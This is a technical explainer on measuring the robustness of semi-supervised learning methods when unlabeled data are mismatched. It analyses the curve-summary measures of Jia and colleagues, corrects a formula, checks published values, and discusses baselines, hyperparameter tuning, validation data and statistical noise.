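A Robustness Analysis Curve (RAC) plots a method's test accuracy, $\mathrm{Acc}(t)$, against the mismatch level $t$. Each point requires training a new model. Jia and colleagues measure accuracy at $t = 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8$ and $1$, and join the six points with straight lines.

It's hard to compare 14 methods on a dozen datasets by looking at their curves, so Jia and colleagues also propose six measures that each reduce a curve to one number. The same formulas work if an experimenter plots macro F1 or some other score against $t$ instead of accuracy.

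### The six measures and two definitions of robustness

| Measure | Formula | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Area under the curve (AUC) | $\int_0^1 \mathrm{Acc}(t)\,dt$ | Average accuracy when every level counts equally |
| Expected accuracy (EA) | $\int_0^1 P(t)\,\mathrm{Acc}(t)\,dt$ | Average accuracy when level $t$ has weight $P(t)$ |
| Worst-case accuracy (WA) | $\min_{t \in [0,1]} \mathrm{Acc}(t)$ | Lowest point of the curve |
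| Expected variation magnitude (EVM) | $\int_0^1 \lvert \mathrm{Acc}'(t) \rvert\,dt$ | Total amount of change, up and down |
| Variation stability (VS) | $\int_0^1 \left[\mathrm{Acc}'(t) - \int_0^1 \mathrm{Acc}'(s)\,ds\right]^2 dt$ | Variance of the slope |
| Robust correlation coefficient (RCC) | $\dfrac{\int_0^1 t\,\mathrm{Acc}(t)\,dt - \frac{1}{2}\int_0^1 \mathrm{Acc}(t)\,dt}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{12}}\,\sqrt{\int_0^1 \mathrm{Acc}(t)^2\,dt - \left(\int_0^1 \mathrm{Acc}(t)\,dt\right)^2}}$ | Correlation between accuracy and $t$ |

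Here $\mathrm{Acc}'(t)$ is the slope of the curve at $t$. The formula for RCC corrects an error in the published version.

AUC, EA and WA describe how high the curve is. EVM, VS and RCC describe its shape, and stay the same if every accuracy rises or falls by the same amount. EVM adds up the sizes of all the changes, so a rise does not cancel a fall. VS is low if accuracy changes at a steady rate, even if it falls steeply. RCC is close to −1 if accuracy falls in a nearly straight line, close to 1 if it rises in one, and undefined if the curve is flat.

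Jia and colleagues also define two kinds of robustness, which compare the curve with its own starting point:

$$\lvert \mathrm{Acc}(0) - \mathrm{EA} \rvert \le \sigma_E \qquad \lvert \mathrm{Acc}(0) - \mathrm{WA} \rvert \le \sigma_W$$

An algorithm that meets the first condition has expected robustness $\sigma_E$, and one that meets the second has worst-case robustness $\sigma_W$. Every algorithm meets both conditions if the $\sigma$ values are large enough, so the useful numbers are the gaps on the left-hand sides of the two conditions, with smaller gaps meaning more robustness. Neither definition includes the supervised-only baseline.

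### Three invented curves

Suppose a supervised-only model has an accuracy of 0.64, and three SSL methods have the following accuracies:

| $t$ | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.70 |

Because straight lines connect the points, the area under A is a sum of trapezoids:

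$$0.2 \times \left(\frac{0.80}{2} + 0.78 + 0.74 + 0.70 + 0.65 + \frac{0.58}{2}\right) = 0.712$$

A falls by 0.02, 0.04, 0.04, 0.05 and 0.07, so its EVM is 0.22. Dividing each change by the step width of 0.2 gives slopes of −0.10, −0.20, −0.20, −0.25 and −0.35, with a mean of −0.22. VS is the average squared distance of the slopes from that mean, which is 0.0066.

The table below gives all the measures, with equal weights for EA, and adds a method that ignores the unlabeled data.

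| | A | B | C | Ignores unlabeled data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC and EA | 0.712 | 0.652 | 0.650 | 0.640 |
| WA | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| EVM | 0.22 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0 |
| VS | 0.0066 | 0.0006 | 0 | 0 |
| RCC | −0.99 | −0.94 | 1 | undefined |
| Gap between Acc(0) and EA | 0.088 | 0.008 | 0.050 | 0 |
| Gap between Acc(0) and WA | 0.22 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |

A has the largest area by 6 points, even though it is 6 points less accurate than the baseline when all the unlabeled data are mismatched ($t = 1$). Its large gains at low levels of mismatch more than offset that loss. Comparing methods by area makes sense for someone who will use the method on many datasets with different amounts of mismatch, but someone with a single dataset at $t = 1$ would only lose accuracy by using A.

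The method that ignores the unlabeled data looks perfectly robust. Its EVM, VS, and both gaps are zero, and its worst-case accuracy equals B's. Only AUC and EA show any disadvantage.

Something like this seems to have happened in the published experiments. ICT and Mean Teacher, which trains a model to agree with a running average of its own earlier versions, had the same accuracy at every level of mismatch in all nine tabular tests. This includes the tests with missing features, where the unlabeled rows are complete at $t = 0$ and all identical at $t = 1$, so the unlabeled rows probably had no noticeable effect on these models. Both methods are as robust as possible by both definitions, but on the wine dataset with unseen classes they scored 92.0% at every level, compared with 96.4% for the supervised-only model.

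C becomes more accurate as the mismatch grows, and some measures penalize it for this. Its EVM is five times B's, and its gap between $\mathrm{Acc}(0)$ and EA is six times B's. C is less accurate than the baseline when the unlabeled data match the labeled data, but EVM and the two gaps don't reflect this weakness because they only compare C's accuracies with each other.

A simple correction is to count only losses. The expected gap becomes $\max(0, \mathrm{Acc}(0) - \mathrm{EA})$, which is 0 for C and stays the same for A and B. The corresponding version of EVM is

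$$\int_0^1 \max(0, -\mathrm{Acc}'(t))\,dt$$

which is 0.22 for A, 0.02 for B and 0 for C.

The penalty for improving affects real comparisons. With labeled film reviews and unlabeled product reviews, Pseudo Label averaged 63.4% accuracy over all levels of mismatch, and its lowest accuracy, 54.5%, came when all the unlabeled reviews were also about films. FreeMatch had 59.1% accuracy at that level, but it averaged 53.7% and fell as low as 50.2%, which is no better than guessing between positive and negative. The expected gap is 0.089 for Pseudo Label and 0.054 for FreeMatch, so FreeMatch counts as more robust by this measure. Pseudo Label's accuracy also changed by an average of 8.4 points from one level to the next, so some of its apparent improvement may be random variation between runs.

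RCC doesn't reflect how much the accuracy changes. On the letter dataset with distribution mismatch, Pseudo Label fell from 66.7% to a low of 65.2% and Fix-A-Step fell from 73.9% to 64.2%, but their RCCs were nearly the same, at −0.977 and −0.976. *Re-Evaluating the Impact of Unseen-Class Unlabeled Data on Semi-Supervised Learning Model* reports the slope of a line fitted to the accuracy curve, which would distinguish the two methods.

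If only the first or the last of six accuracies differs from the rest, the RCC formula gives ±0.631, whether the difference is 0.1 points or 30. An ordinary correlation over the six points, which the published values appear to use, gives ±0.655. This value, positive or negative, appears eight times in the Image-CLEF results, in curves that are almost flat. The size of the change in accuracy should therefore always be reported with RCC.

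### The area under a ROC curve is a different measure

In machine learning, "AUC" usually means the area under a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which measures how well a detector separates two groups. Papers on unseen classes often report this measure, so it's easy to confuse with the area under a RAC.

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Semi-supervised Learning by Wisely Leveraging Open-set Data*, report accuracy and ROC area separately. Their CIFAR-10 experiments have six known classes and four unseen ones. They measure accuracy only on test images from the known classes, and use the whole test set to measure ROC area for distinguishing images of known classes from images of unseen ones.

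A ROC curve plots the fraction of foreign images a detector catches against the fraction of known images it wrongly flags, as its threshold changes. The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen foreign image gets a higher foreignness score than a randomly chosen known one. Suppose a detector gives two badgers (foreign) scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three foxes (known) scores of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. The badger has the higher score in five of the six badger-fox pairs, so the area is $5/6 \approx 0.83$.

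| | Area under a RAC | Area under a ROC curve |
|---|---|---|
| Horizontal axis | Mismatch level of the training data | Fraction of known images wrongly flagged |
| Trained models required | At least one per mismatch level | One |
| Test data | Known classes only | Known and unseen classes |
| Result of random guessing | Depends on the number of classes | 0.5 |

A model can have a high ROC area and a low accuracy. For example, it might detect every badger but still confuse foxes with wolves. ROC area is also computed for one trained model, and so for only one mismatch level. In Yang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment with 100 labels per class, 20,000 of the 49,100 unlabeled images come from unseen classes, which gives a single point at $t \approx 0.41$.

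### An error in the formula for RCC

The derivation of RCC in Jia and colleagues' appendix starts with the standard formula for a correlation, which includes the average of $t$, or $\int_0^1 t\,dt$. This integral is $\frac{1}{2}$, but the derivation replaces it with 1. The published formula is therefore

$$\frac{\int_0^1 t\,\mathrm{Acc}(t)\,dt - \int_0^1 \mathrm{Acc}(t)\,dt}{\sqrt{\int_0^1 t^2\,dt - 1}\,\sqrt{\int_0^1 \mathrm{Acc}(t)^2\,dt - \left(\int_0^1 \mathrm{Acc}(t)\,dt\right)^2}}$$

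The integral of $t^2$ from 0 to 1 is $\frac{1}{3}$, so the expression under the first square root is $\frac{1}{3} - 1 = -\frac{2}{3}$, and the root has no real value. With the correct average of $t$, $\frac{1}{2}$, the expression is $\frac{1}{3} - \frac{1}{4} = \frac{1}{12}$. The numerator should also subtract only half of the area, as in the corrected formula in the table of measures. Guo and colleagues repeat the error in their 2025 review.

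The mistake doesn't seem to have affected the published results. Even without the impossible root, the published numerator could never be positive, because $t$ is never greater than 1. But the results include positive values, such as 0.977 for FreeMatch on the letter dataset with missing features, so the researchers must have used another formula.

### Published values that don't fit the definitions

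The published values of EVM do not match its definition as the integral of $\lvert \mathrm{Acc}'(t) \rvert$, which is at least as large as the difference in accuracy between any two points on the curve. On CIFAR-10 with gray images, FreeMatch fell from 0.645 to a low of 0.423, so its EVM must be at least 0.222 under this definition, but the published value is 0.045. Dividing 0.222 by the five steps between the six levels gives 0.044, which agrees with 0.045 if the accuracies are rounded. The published EVM therefore appears to be the average absolute change per step, one fifth of the integral.

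Fix-A-Step's results on the iris dataset with unseen classes allow a similar test of VS and RCC. Its accuracy is 1.000 on matching data and 0.985 at its lowest, and its average is 0.998. These numbers fit a curve that stays at 1.000 up to $t = 0.8$ and drops to 0.985 at $t = 1$. For this curve:

| | Published value | Value from the definition | Alternative calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| EVM | 0.003 | 0.015 | 0.003, average absolute change per step |
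| VS | 0.006 | 0.0009 | 0.006, standard deviation of the five changes |
| RCC | −0.655 | −0.631 | −0.655, ordinary correlation over the six points |

All three published values match the alternative calculations, so VS appears to be a standard deviation of changes per step, not a variance of slopes.

Other rows support this reading of VS. If the average absolute change over five steps is $m$, the standard deviation of the changes can't exceed $2m$, and the variance of the slopes can't exceed $100m^2$. On iris with distribution mismatch, Pseudo Label has a published EVM of 0.001 and VS of 0.002. Even if the EVM was 0.0015 before rounding, the variance of the slopes could be at most 0.0002. The published VS is too large to be that variance, but it is within the limit for the standard deviation of the changes.

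The published AUC may be a plain average of the six accuracies, whereas the trapezoid calculation gives the first and last levels half the weight of the others. The evidence is one row in the same iris test, for virtual adversarial training. Its accuracy is 1.000 on matching data and 0.996 at its lowest, and its RCC is −0.655, which fits a single drop at $t = 1$. That curve has a plain average of 0.9993 and a trapezoid area of 0.9996. The published AUC is 0.999, which matches the plain average to three decimals. For curve A the two calculations give 0.708 and 0.712, so the choice matters much less than it does for EVM.

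Four rows don't fit either version of EVM. In one of them, FixMatch's accuracy on CIFAR-100 with gray images fell from 0.401 to a low of 0.336. That requires an average change of at least about 0.013 per step, but the published EVM is 0.011. The published VS is 0.013, so the two values were probably swapped. A swap would also explain the values for ICT and SoftMatch in the same test and for FlexMatch on AG News with unseen classes.

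These are all inferences from rounded numbers. Applying the script that calculated the measures to the Fix-A-Step curve would show which formula it uses. An EVM of 0.015 would mean that it uses the published definition, and an EVM of 0.003 would mean that it averages over steps. *LAMDA-SSL*, the toolkit used for the experiments, has its own evaluation functions, but users still have to collect accuracies from models trained at different mismatch levels before calculating any of these measures. Anyone who publishes new results should state the formulas used and report the accuracy at each level, so that readers can recalculate the measures.

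VS is probably a standard deviation that can't exceed twice the EVM, so some of the close agreement Jia and colleagues find between the two measures is probably inevitable. This weakens their inference that when a method's accuracy changes more, it also changes less predictably. SoftMatch on gray CIFAR-10 images is a clear exception to that pattern. Its accuracy fell by 21 points in nearly equal steps, so it has one of the highest EVMs in that test, 0.042, but a VS of only 0.009. UDA lost less accuracy but did so less predictably, with an EVM of 0.019 and a VS of 0.025.

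### Which tests the average robustness scores include

Jia and colleagues also rank the methods by their average gaps to summarize robustness across settings. For the 14 deep learning methods, these averages appear to cover only four tests: CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with gray images, and the same two datasets with unseen classes. Recalculating the averages from these four tests reproduces 27 of the 28 published numbers to within rounding. The exception is FreeMatch's average worst-case gap, which was published as 0.157 but is 0.1555 when recalculated.

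If this is right, the ranking only shows which methods were robust on two collections of small photographs, and it includes no text, tables or tests of distribution mismatch. This matters for anyone choosing a method for news stories or loan records.

The recalculation also shows how much the absolute value in the definition can matter. On CIFAR-100 with gray images, MTCF scored 17.0% when all the unlabeled images were in color, and averaged 27.3% over all levels. The absolute value turns this improvement into an expected gap of 0.103. MTCF's average gap over the four tests is 0.077, the worst of the 14 methods. It would be 0.052 if improvements counted as zero, and 0.026 if they counted as negative.

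In the same test, MTCF's accuracy was lowest on matching data, so its worst-case gap is zero and it is perfectly robust by the second definition. But the supervised-only model scored 36.8%, more than twice MTCF's accuracy at $t = 0$.

### Choosing weights for the mismatch levels

Expected accuracy (EA) depends on $P(t)$, which should describe how likely each mismatch level is in practice. Jia and colleagues weight every level equally in their published averages, which makes EA the same as AUC. Other weights can change which method looks best. The table below uses sums over the six levels.

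| Weights for $t = 0, 0.2, \ldots, 1$ | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.708 | 0.652 | 0.650 |
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1, 0, 0 | 0.778 | 0.658 | 0.616 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 | 0.613 | 0.644 | 0.690 |

If most of the data probably match, A is the best choice by 12 points. If most of the data are probably mismatched, C is the best and A is below the baseline. Equal weights suit a benchmark for general use, where nobody knows what data people will have, but they assume that a dataset with no mismatch is as common as one in which nothing matches.

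In a share design, $t$ is the fraction of unlabeled examples that are mismatched, so a user can estimate it from a random sample instead of guessing. This is quick for feature mismatch because the user can see which examples are mismatched. If 30 of 100 randomly chosen photographs are black and white, the true share is probably between 21% and 39%. On the curves at about $t = 0.3$, accuracy is 0.76 for A, 0.655 for B and 0.63 for C. In a severity design, a small sample doesn't give $t$ directly, because the user also has to judge how strong the mismatch is on the experimenter's scale.

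The scale itself is another choice that affects the results. Suppose the unlabeled photographs are blurred, and one experimenter defines $t$ by the radius of the blur. Another uses its area, which is proportional to the square of the radius. The same six models then have mismatch levels of 0, 0.04, 0.16, 0.36, 0.64 and 1. The area under A falls from 0.712 to 0.677, and the order of B and C reverses:

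| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC with $t$ as radius | 0.712 | 0.652 | 0.650 |
| AUC with $t$ as area | 0.677 | 0.649 | 0.666 |

VS and RCC also change with the scale. WA doesn't, because the lowest accuracy is the same wherever it falls on the axis. EVM as defined doesn't either, because it adds up the rises and falls regardless of the distance between them. WA and EVM are therefore safer when the mismatch level has no natural unit.

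### What six levels can miss

The worst case in an experiment is only the worst of the levels tested. Joining the measured points with straight lines can't reveal a lower accuracy between them, and it hides sudden changes. Suppose a method keeps an accuracy of 0.75 until 95% of the unlabeled images are gray, then falls to 0.55 when all of them are. The line between $t = 0.8$ and $t = 1$ gives 0.65 at $t = 0.9$, which is 10 percentage points too low.

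Accuracy could plausibly change suddenly near $t = 1$ in a share design because the last matching data disappears there. In the CIFAR-10 test with gray images, about 5,000 unlabeled images are still in color at $t = 0.8$, but none are at $t = 1$. A method might learn a lot from the first few hundred color images. Adding levels at 0.9 and 0.95 would show whether it does, but would require six more training runs per method on top of the original 18.

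Leaving out the highest level is also risky. Curve A crosses the baseline at about $t = 0.83$, so an experiment that stopped at $t = 0.8$ would show A above the baseline at every level tested. That range may be realistic for some applications, but the results would not cover data that are entirely mismatched.

The number of levels also affects EVM if it is an average per step. Curve A falls by 22 points in total, which gives an EVM of 0.044 with six levels but 0.022 with 11, although the method is no more robust. Total change doesn't depend on the number of levels if the curve only falls. If the curve goes up and down, more levels can reveal more changes, and random variation between runs also adds to the total.

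### Gain over the baseline at each level

None of the six measures compares an SSL method with a model that doesn't use the unlabeled data. The simplest way to make this comparison is to subtract the supervised-only accuracy at each level:

$$G(t) = \mathrm{Acc}(t) - \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{sup}}$$

The baseline is usually the same at every $t$, because the labeled data don't change. For the three invented curves, the gains in percentage points are:

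| $t$ | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +16 | +14 | +10 | +6 | +1 | −6 | −6 |
| B | +2 | +2 | +1 | +1 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| C | −4 | −2 | 0 | +2 | +4 | +6 | −4 |

This table shows the levels at which the unlabeled data are worth using. A is worth using up to about $t = 0.83$, and C from about $t = 0.4$. B does no harm at any of the six levels, but its gains are small. The method that ignores the unlabeled data has a gain of zero everywhere, so it no longer looks better than methods that make good use of them.

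Safe SSL requires the lowest gain to be at least zero, so the lowest gain also directly tests whether a method is safe. The lowest gain is the worst-case accuracy minus the baseline, and the average gain is the AUC minus the baseline. Both can be computed from numbers that Jia and colleagues already report.

Differences are better than ratios here. A ratio would give the fraction of a method's original gain that remains, such as 6 of 16 points for A at $t = 0.6$. For C this fraction would be $2/(-4) = -50\%$, which has no useful meaning, and for B a change of one point would move it from 100% to 50%.

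Looking at gains also changes how real methods compare. The table below uses the four CIFAR tests that appear to make up the published robustness scores. The gaps are Jia and colleagues' averages, converted to percentage points, and the gains are recalculated from their accuracies.

| Method | Average expected gap | Average worst-case gap | Average gain | Lowest gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UASD | 0.3 | 0.2 | about 0 | −0.8 |
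| Pseudo Label | 0.8 | 1.4 | +2.7 | +0.1 |
| FreeMatch | 6.6 | 15.7 | +5.2 | −5.8 |
| MTCF | 7.7 | 11.8 | −4.0 | −21.0 |

UASD has the smallest gaps of all 14 deep learning methods, and Jia and colleagues list it among the methods with good robustness. But it was hardly more accurate than the supervised-only model at any level, so it had almost no gain to lose. Pseudo Label is the better choice despite its larger gaps. It gained 2.7 points on average and never fell below the baseline in these tests, although its lowest gain, 0.1 points, is too small to distinguish from zero with three runs. FreeMatch gained almost twice as much on average, but whether that is worth the risk of losing 5.8 points depends on how likely the user thinks a severe mismatch is.

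## Baselines, tuning and random variation

Factors other than the mismatched data can cause an SSL method to fall below the supervised-only baseline as the mismatch grows. The baseline may have had more tuning or better pretraining, the SSL method may have used unsuitable settings, or the difference may be due to chance.

### Pretrained models that learn from labels alone

A fair baseline has the same architecture, pretraining and tuning effort as the SSL method. Pretraining is especially important to match because it can give a model much of what it would otherwise learn from unlabeled data.

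Zhang, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Semi-Supervised Learning in the Era of Foundation Models*, tested whether SSL still helps large pretrained image networks. They chose six datasets on which such networks do poorly without further training, covering textures, scenes, satellite images, retina scans, object counting and distance estimation in road scenes. They used two label budgets per dataset, for 12 settings in total. The networks were CLIP, which was trained on captioned images, and DINOv2, which was trained on images alone. They either trained all of a network's parameters or froze them and trained a small set of added ones with LoRA or AdaptFormer. The table gives average accuracy over the 12 settings in percent. FineSSL is a recent SSL method for pretrained networks.

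| Network and trained parameters | Labels only | FixMatch | FlexMatch | SoftMatch | FineSSL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, all | 47.4 | 43.7 | 45.3 | 46.3 | 19.5 |
| CLIP, LoRA | 55.7 | 53.7 | 56.2 | 59.7 | 53.9 |
| CLIP, AdaptFormer | 55.5 | 53.7 | 53.9 | 56.3 | 51.6 |
| DINOv2, all | 43.5 | 38.3 | 37.5 | 40.1 | 23.9 |
| DINOv2, LoRA | 56.0 | 47.6 | 48.6 | 50.2 | 49.8 |
| DINOv2, AdaptFormer | 51.6 | 47.7 | 47.8 | 48.5 | 46.8 |

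SSL beat training on labels alone in only three of these 24 comparisons, although the labeled and unlabeled images came from the same datasets.

However, much of the labels-only baseline's lead comes from the road scenes. With DINOv2, LoRA and ten labels per class, its accuracy on them was 71.7%, compared with 27.9% for SoftMatch. Without the two road-scene settings, SoftMatch trails the baseline by an average of 0.7 points instead of 5.8 with DINOv2 and LoRA, and it beats the baseline in the other three LoRA and AdaptFormer comparisons.

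The tuning was also unequal. If the published search ranges form a grid, the labels-only baseline with LoRA was tuned over 24 combinations of settings and the SSL methods over three. When Zhang and colleagues later fixed the size of the LoRA matrices at the value used for the SSL methods, the baseline's accuracy on the road scenes fell from 71.7% to 54.0%. The baseline was still far ahead of SoftMatch, but a large part of its original lead may have come from the wider search.

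Zhang and colleagues also got good results from unlabeled data with a simple form of self-training. They trained several labels-only models, averaged their predicted classes for each unlabeled image, and trained a new model on the result. The best version averaged 60.5% to 61.5%. It combined predictions from CLIP and DINOv2, so it drew on more pretraining than any single labels-only model. An ensemble of the labels-only models would be a fairer baseline, but the main comparison doesn't include one.

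In *Triple Expert Learning from Noisy Labels for Semi-Supervised Vision Foundation Model Adaptation*, Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026) found much larger gains from SSL. They froze a pretrained network and trained only LoRA parameters and a classifier. Their own method, TriNoL, has separate LoRA parameters for pseudo-labels of high, medium and low confidence.

| Dataset and labels per class | Labels only, % | FixMatch, % | TriNoL, % |
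|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 4 | 64.4 | 77.3 | 80.9 |
| CIFAR-100, 100 | 84.6 | 86.4 | 86.8 |
| Food-101, 2 | 61.6 | 75.1 | 88.4 |
| Food-101, 10 | 82.3 | 88.9 | 90.2 |

The two papers may disagree because they use different datasets. Pretrained networks already do well on CIFAR-100 and photographs of food, so most of their pseudo-labels are probably correct, and SSL can make up for a shortage of labels. Zhang and colleagues deliberately chose tasks that are hard for such networks, where more of the pseudo-labels are wrong.

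Neither paper settles whether SSL with a pretrained network is safe under mismatch. Liu and colleagues added the other bird species in Semi-Aves to the unlabeled data, which lowered accuracy from 65.8% to 60.5% for FixMatch and from 68.0% to 61.8% for TriNoL. But they don't report labels-only accuracy for this dataset, so readers can't tell whether either method fell below that baseline.

### How pretraining can hide a mismatch

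Pretraining on ImageNet could flatten the Image-CLEF curves of Jia and colleagues in two ways.

One problem is leakage, because the network was trained on ImageNet, which is also one of the test's three collections. Its pseudo-labels will be unusually accurate for any unlabeled images it has already trained on. A user whose unlabeled images are new to the network won't have this advantage.

Pretraining on varied pictures also makes a network less sensitive to differences in style. A network trained on many photographs and drawings of buses may represent both similarly, so a mismatch between them does little harm. This benefit comes from the network, not the SSL method, so anyone who uses the same network gets it.

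An experimenter could separate the two explanations by repeating the test with a network whose pretraining data exclude all three collections. If the curve stays flat, leakage wasn't the reason. This is harder with networks like CLIP, because checking millions of pretraining images for overlap takes a lot of work.

### Fixed or tuned settings

Jia and colleagues keep each method's hyperparameters fixed across all mismatch levels. Most methods with a confidence threshold use 0.95, UDA uses 0.8, and all the deep learning methods use the same learning rate.

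Fixed settings need no labeled validation data. They also make the curve easier to interpret, because only the data change along it.

But a threshold that works for matching data may be wrong for mismatched data. In the earlier fox example, a threshold of 0.97 instead of 0.95 would have kept the model from training on its first mistake. A collapse at $t = 1$ may therefore be caused by the method itself or only by its default threshold.

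An experimenter could check this by training each method at $t = 1$ with thresholds of, say, 0.8, 0.95 and 0.99. The best of the three test accuracies is a useful upper limit, but not a fair score, because choosing it requires the test labels. If even that accuracy is below the baseline's, the default threshold doesn't explain the failure.

Fixed settings that differ between methods also make it harder to explain why one method is more robust than another. Jia and colleagues suggest that UDA is more robust than FixMatch because it applies a threshold to labeled examples as well as unlabeled ones. But UDA also had a lower confidence threshold and a different temperature (a setting that controls how sharp the predicted probabilities are), so any of these three differences could be the reason.

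The published settings also seem to contain a mistake. For Pi-Model and Mean Teacher, the weight of the unsupervised loss is supposed to warm up during the first 40% of training, but the formula takes the maximum of the warm-up value and 1 instead of the minimum. As printed, the weight starts at 1 and ends at 2.5, so there is no warm-up.

### Tuning with a limited budget

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Systematic comparison of semi-supervised and self-supervised learning for medical image classification*, tested whether tuning is worthwhile with few labels and limited computing power. They compared six semi-supervised methods, seven self-supervised methods, which first learn features from unlabeled images, and three baselines trained only on labeled data. For each dataset, every method got the same amount of time on one graphics processor, between 25 and 100 hours. Within that time,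 a program tried random settings and kept the model with the best validation accuracy. The validation set was never larger than the labeled training set. The researchers repeated the whole search five times.

The table shows the gain in balanced accuracy over the best labels-only model, in percentage points.

| Method | Colon tissue | Kidney cells | Heart ultrasound | Retina photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
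| MixMatch | +12.4 | +3.7 | −0.2 | +5.7 |
| FixMatch | +9.3 | +2.9 | +0.2 | −4.5 |
| FlexMatch | +11.1 | +4.5 | −1.1 | −4.2 |
| Pseudo Label | +0.6 | −1.4 | −4.4 | −3.2 |
| SimCLR (self-supervised) | +11.0 | +5.9 | −7.8 | +1.6 |

The heart ultrasound images in Huang and colleagues' study come from the same Boston collection as Heart2Heart, so some of the unlabeled images show views outside the four known classes, although mismatch was not the study's focus. Only FixMatch beat the baseline on this dataset, and all seven self-supervised methods scored 1.9 to 18.8 points below it. The baseline's accuracy was already 94.9%, which left little room for improvement.

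They also compared tuning with reusing the best settings from another dataset. Reusing settings needs no validation set, so they added the validation images to the training data.

| Method and dataset | Tuned, % | Settings from kidney cells, % | Settings from CIFAR-10, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| MixMatch, retina | 77.1 | 61.8 | Training failed |
| MixMatch, heart | 94.7 | 92.7 | 74.7 |
| Mean Teacher, heart | 93.7 | 91.2 | 58.3 |
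| FixMatch, heart | 95.1 | 95.1 | 95.7 |
| FlexMatch, retina | 67.2 | 72.8 | 74.5 |

Reusing settings instead of tuning them can change which methods look good. On retina photographs, MixMatch scored well above the best labels-only model (71.5%) with tuned settings and well below it with reused ones. FixMatch was much less sensitive to this change. FlexMatch did better with reused settings, though the extra training labels may explain some of that improvement.

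Giving every method the same tuning time favors fast methods, because they can try more settings. Oliver and colleagues instead gave every method the same number of trials, which lets slow methods use more computation. Equal time is closer to what a user with one machine faces.

Tuning at every mismatch level is slow. Five 25-hour searches at each of six levels would take 750 hours per method on the colon tissue images alone. Tuning once and reusing the settings would take less time. *Deep Semi-Supervised Learning for Time Series Classification* (2021) did this when varying the amount of labeled data, tuning each model on each dataset for 100 hours at a single amount. The equivalent for a robustness curve would be to tune at $t = 0$, which shows what happens to a user who expects matching data and gets mismatched data. Tuning at $t = 1$ as well would show how much of the lost accuracy a user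 could recover by retuning.

### Which validation data to use under mismatch

The best validation data are labeled examples set aside from $D_L$, because they come from the same distribution as the test data. They remain valid whatever the unlabeled data contain, so users can tune without knowing the mismatch level. The candidates should include a model with $\lambda_u = 0$, which ignores the unlabeled data. If this model beats every SSL setting in validation, the user can choose it instead.

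Labeled validation examples count toward the label budget. If an SSL method trains on 100 labels and uses another 100 for validation, the baseline should also have all 200 available for training or tuning.

A small validation set can be enough to find good settings even if it is too small to rank good methods. Oliver and colleagues doubted that tuning on so few examples would help much, but all 16 methods in Huang and colleagues' experiments improved as the search went on. Some of this improvement came from longer training. Still, the difference between good and bad settings for MixMatch on the retina photographs was about 15 points, which is large enough to detect easily with 600 validation images.

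*DMT* (2020) proposes a finer measure than accuracy for small validation sets. With 200 images, accuracy can only change in steps of 0.5 points. *DMT* instead scores each correctly classified image by the probability the model gave to the right class, so a correct answer at 90% confidence counts for more than one at 55%. This helps in comparing similar settings of one method. It is riskier for comparing different methods, because pseudo-labeling tends to make models more confident whether or not they are more accurate.

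Zhang and colleagues tune models without validation labels. They set aside unlabeled images and calculate seven criteria for each model, most of which measure how well its predictions agree with natural clusters in the data. They then choose the settings with the best average rank. On average, the chosen settings gave an accuracy 2.6 points below the best available, compared with 8.9 points for a random choice.

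This method could fail under mismatch if the validation images come from the mismatched unlabeled data. Suppose half of the photographs of foxes and wolves are black and white, and the network's features form one cluster of color photographs and another of black-and-white ones. A model that labeled every color photograph a fox and every black-and-white one a wolf would agree with the clusters perfectly. Zhang and colleagues tested their criteria only on matching data, so someone evaluating robustness should first check that the criteria still choose good settings at $t = 1$.

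Labeled examples from the mismatched source are unsuitable for tuning robust semi-supervised learning methods. The user doesn't have those labels, and settings that work well for one kind of data, such as black-and-white photographs, may not be the best for another, such as color photographs.

### How large chance differences are

A test set is a sample, so the measured accuracy differs from the true accuracy by chance. For a true accuracy $p$ and $n$ test examples, the standard error is

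$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With $p = 0.9$ and $n = 250$, this gives the earlier figure of 1.9 points for Image-CLEF. Many published differences on Image-CLEF are far smaller. When the labeled images came from ImageNet and the mismatched ones from Caltech-256, the supervised-only model was 90.9% accurate. The averages over all mismatch levels were 90.7% for Pseudo Label, 90.4% for SoftMatch and 90.2% for FixMatch. The largest difference from the supervised-only model, 0.7 points, is equivalent to fewer than two images out of 250.

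The table gives the standard error for the baseline in several of Jia and colleagues' tests.

| Dataset | Test examples | Baseline accuracy, % | Standard error, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris, missing features | 60 | 93.7 | 3.1 |
| Wine, missing features | 74 | 93.8 | 2.8 |
| Image-CLEF, labeled images from ImageNet | 250 | 90.9 | 1.8 |
| CIFAR-10, gray images | 10,000 | 47.3 | 0.5 |
| IMDB/Amazon | 24,950 | 57.1 | 0.3 |
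| AG News, shortened stories | 59,900 | 84.4 | 0.1 |

Averaging three runs doesn't reduce this error if they all use the same test images. But two methods tested on the same images tend to get the same ones wrong, so the difference between them is more certain than either accuracy. That difference depends only on the images that exactly one method gets right. Suppose only method A gets six images right and only method B gets four others right. A is 0.8 points more accurate, with a standard error of 1.3 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

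An exact sign test on these images gives the smallest difference that can be significant at the 5% level. If the methods were equally good, each image would be equally likely to favor either one. Five images that all favor A give a two-sided p-value of $2 \times 0.5^5 = 6.25\%$, and six give 3.1%. A single run of each method can therefore distinguish them only if A is at least six images, or 2.4 points, ahead.

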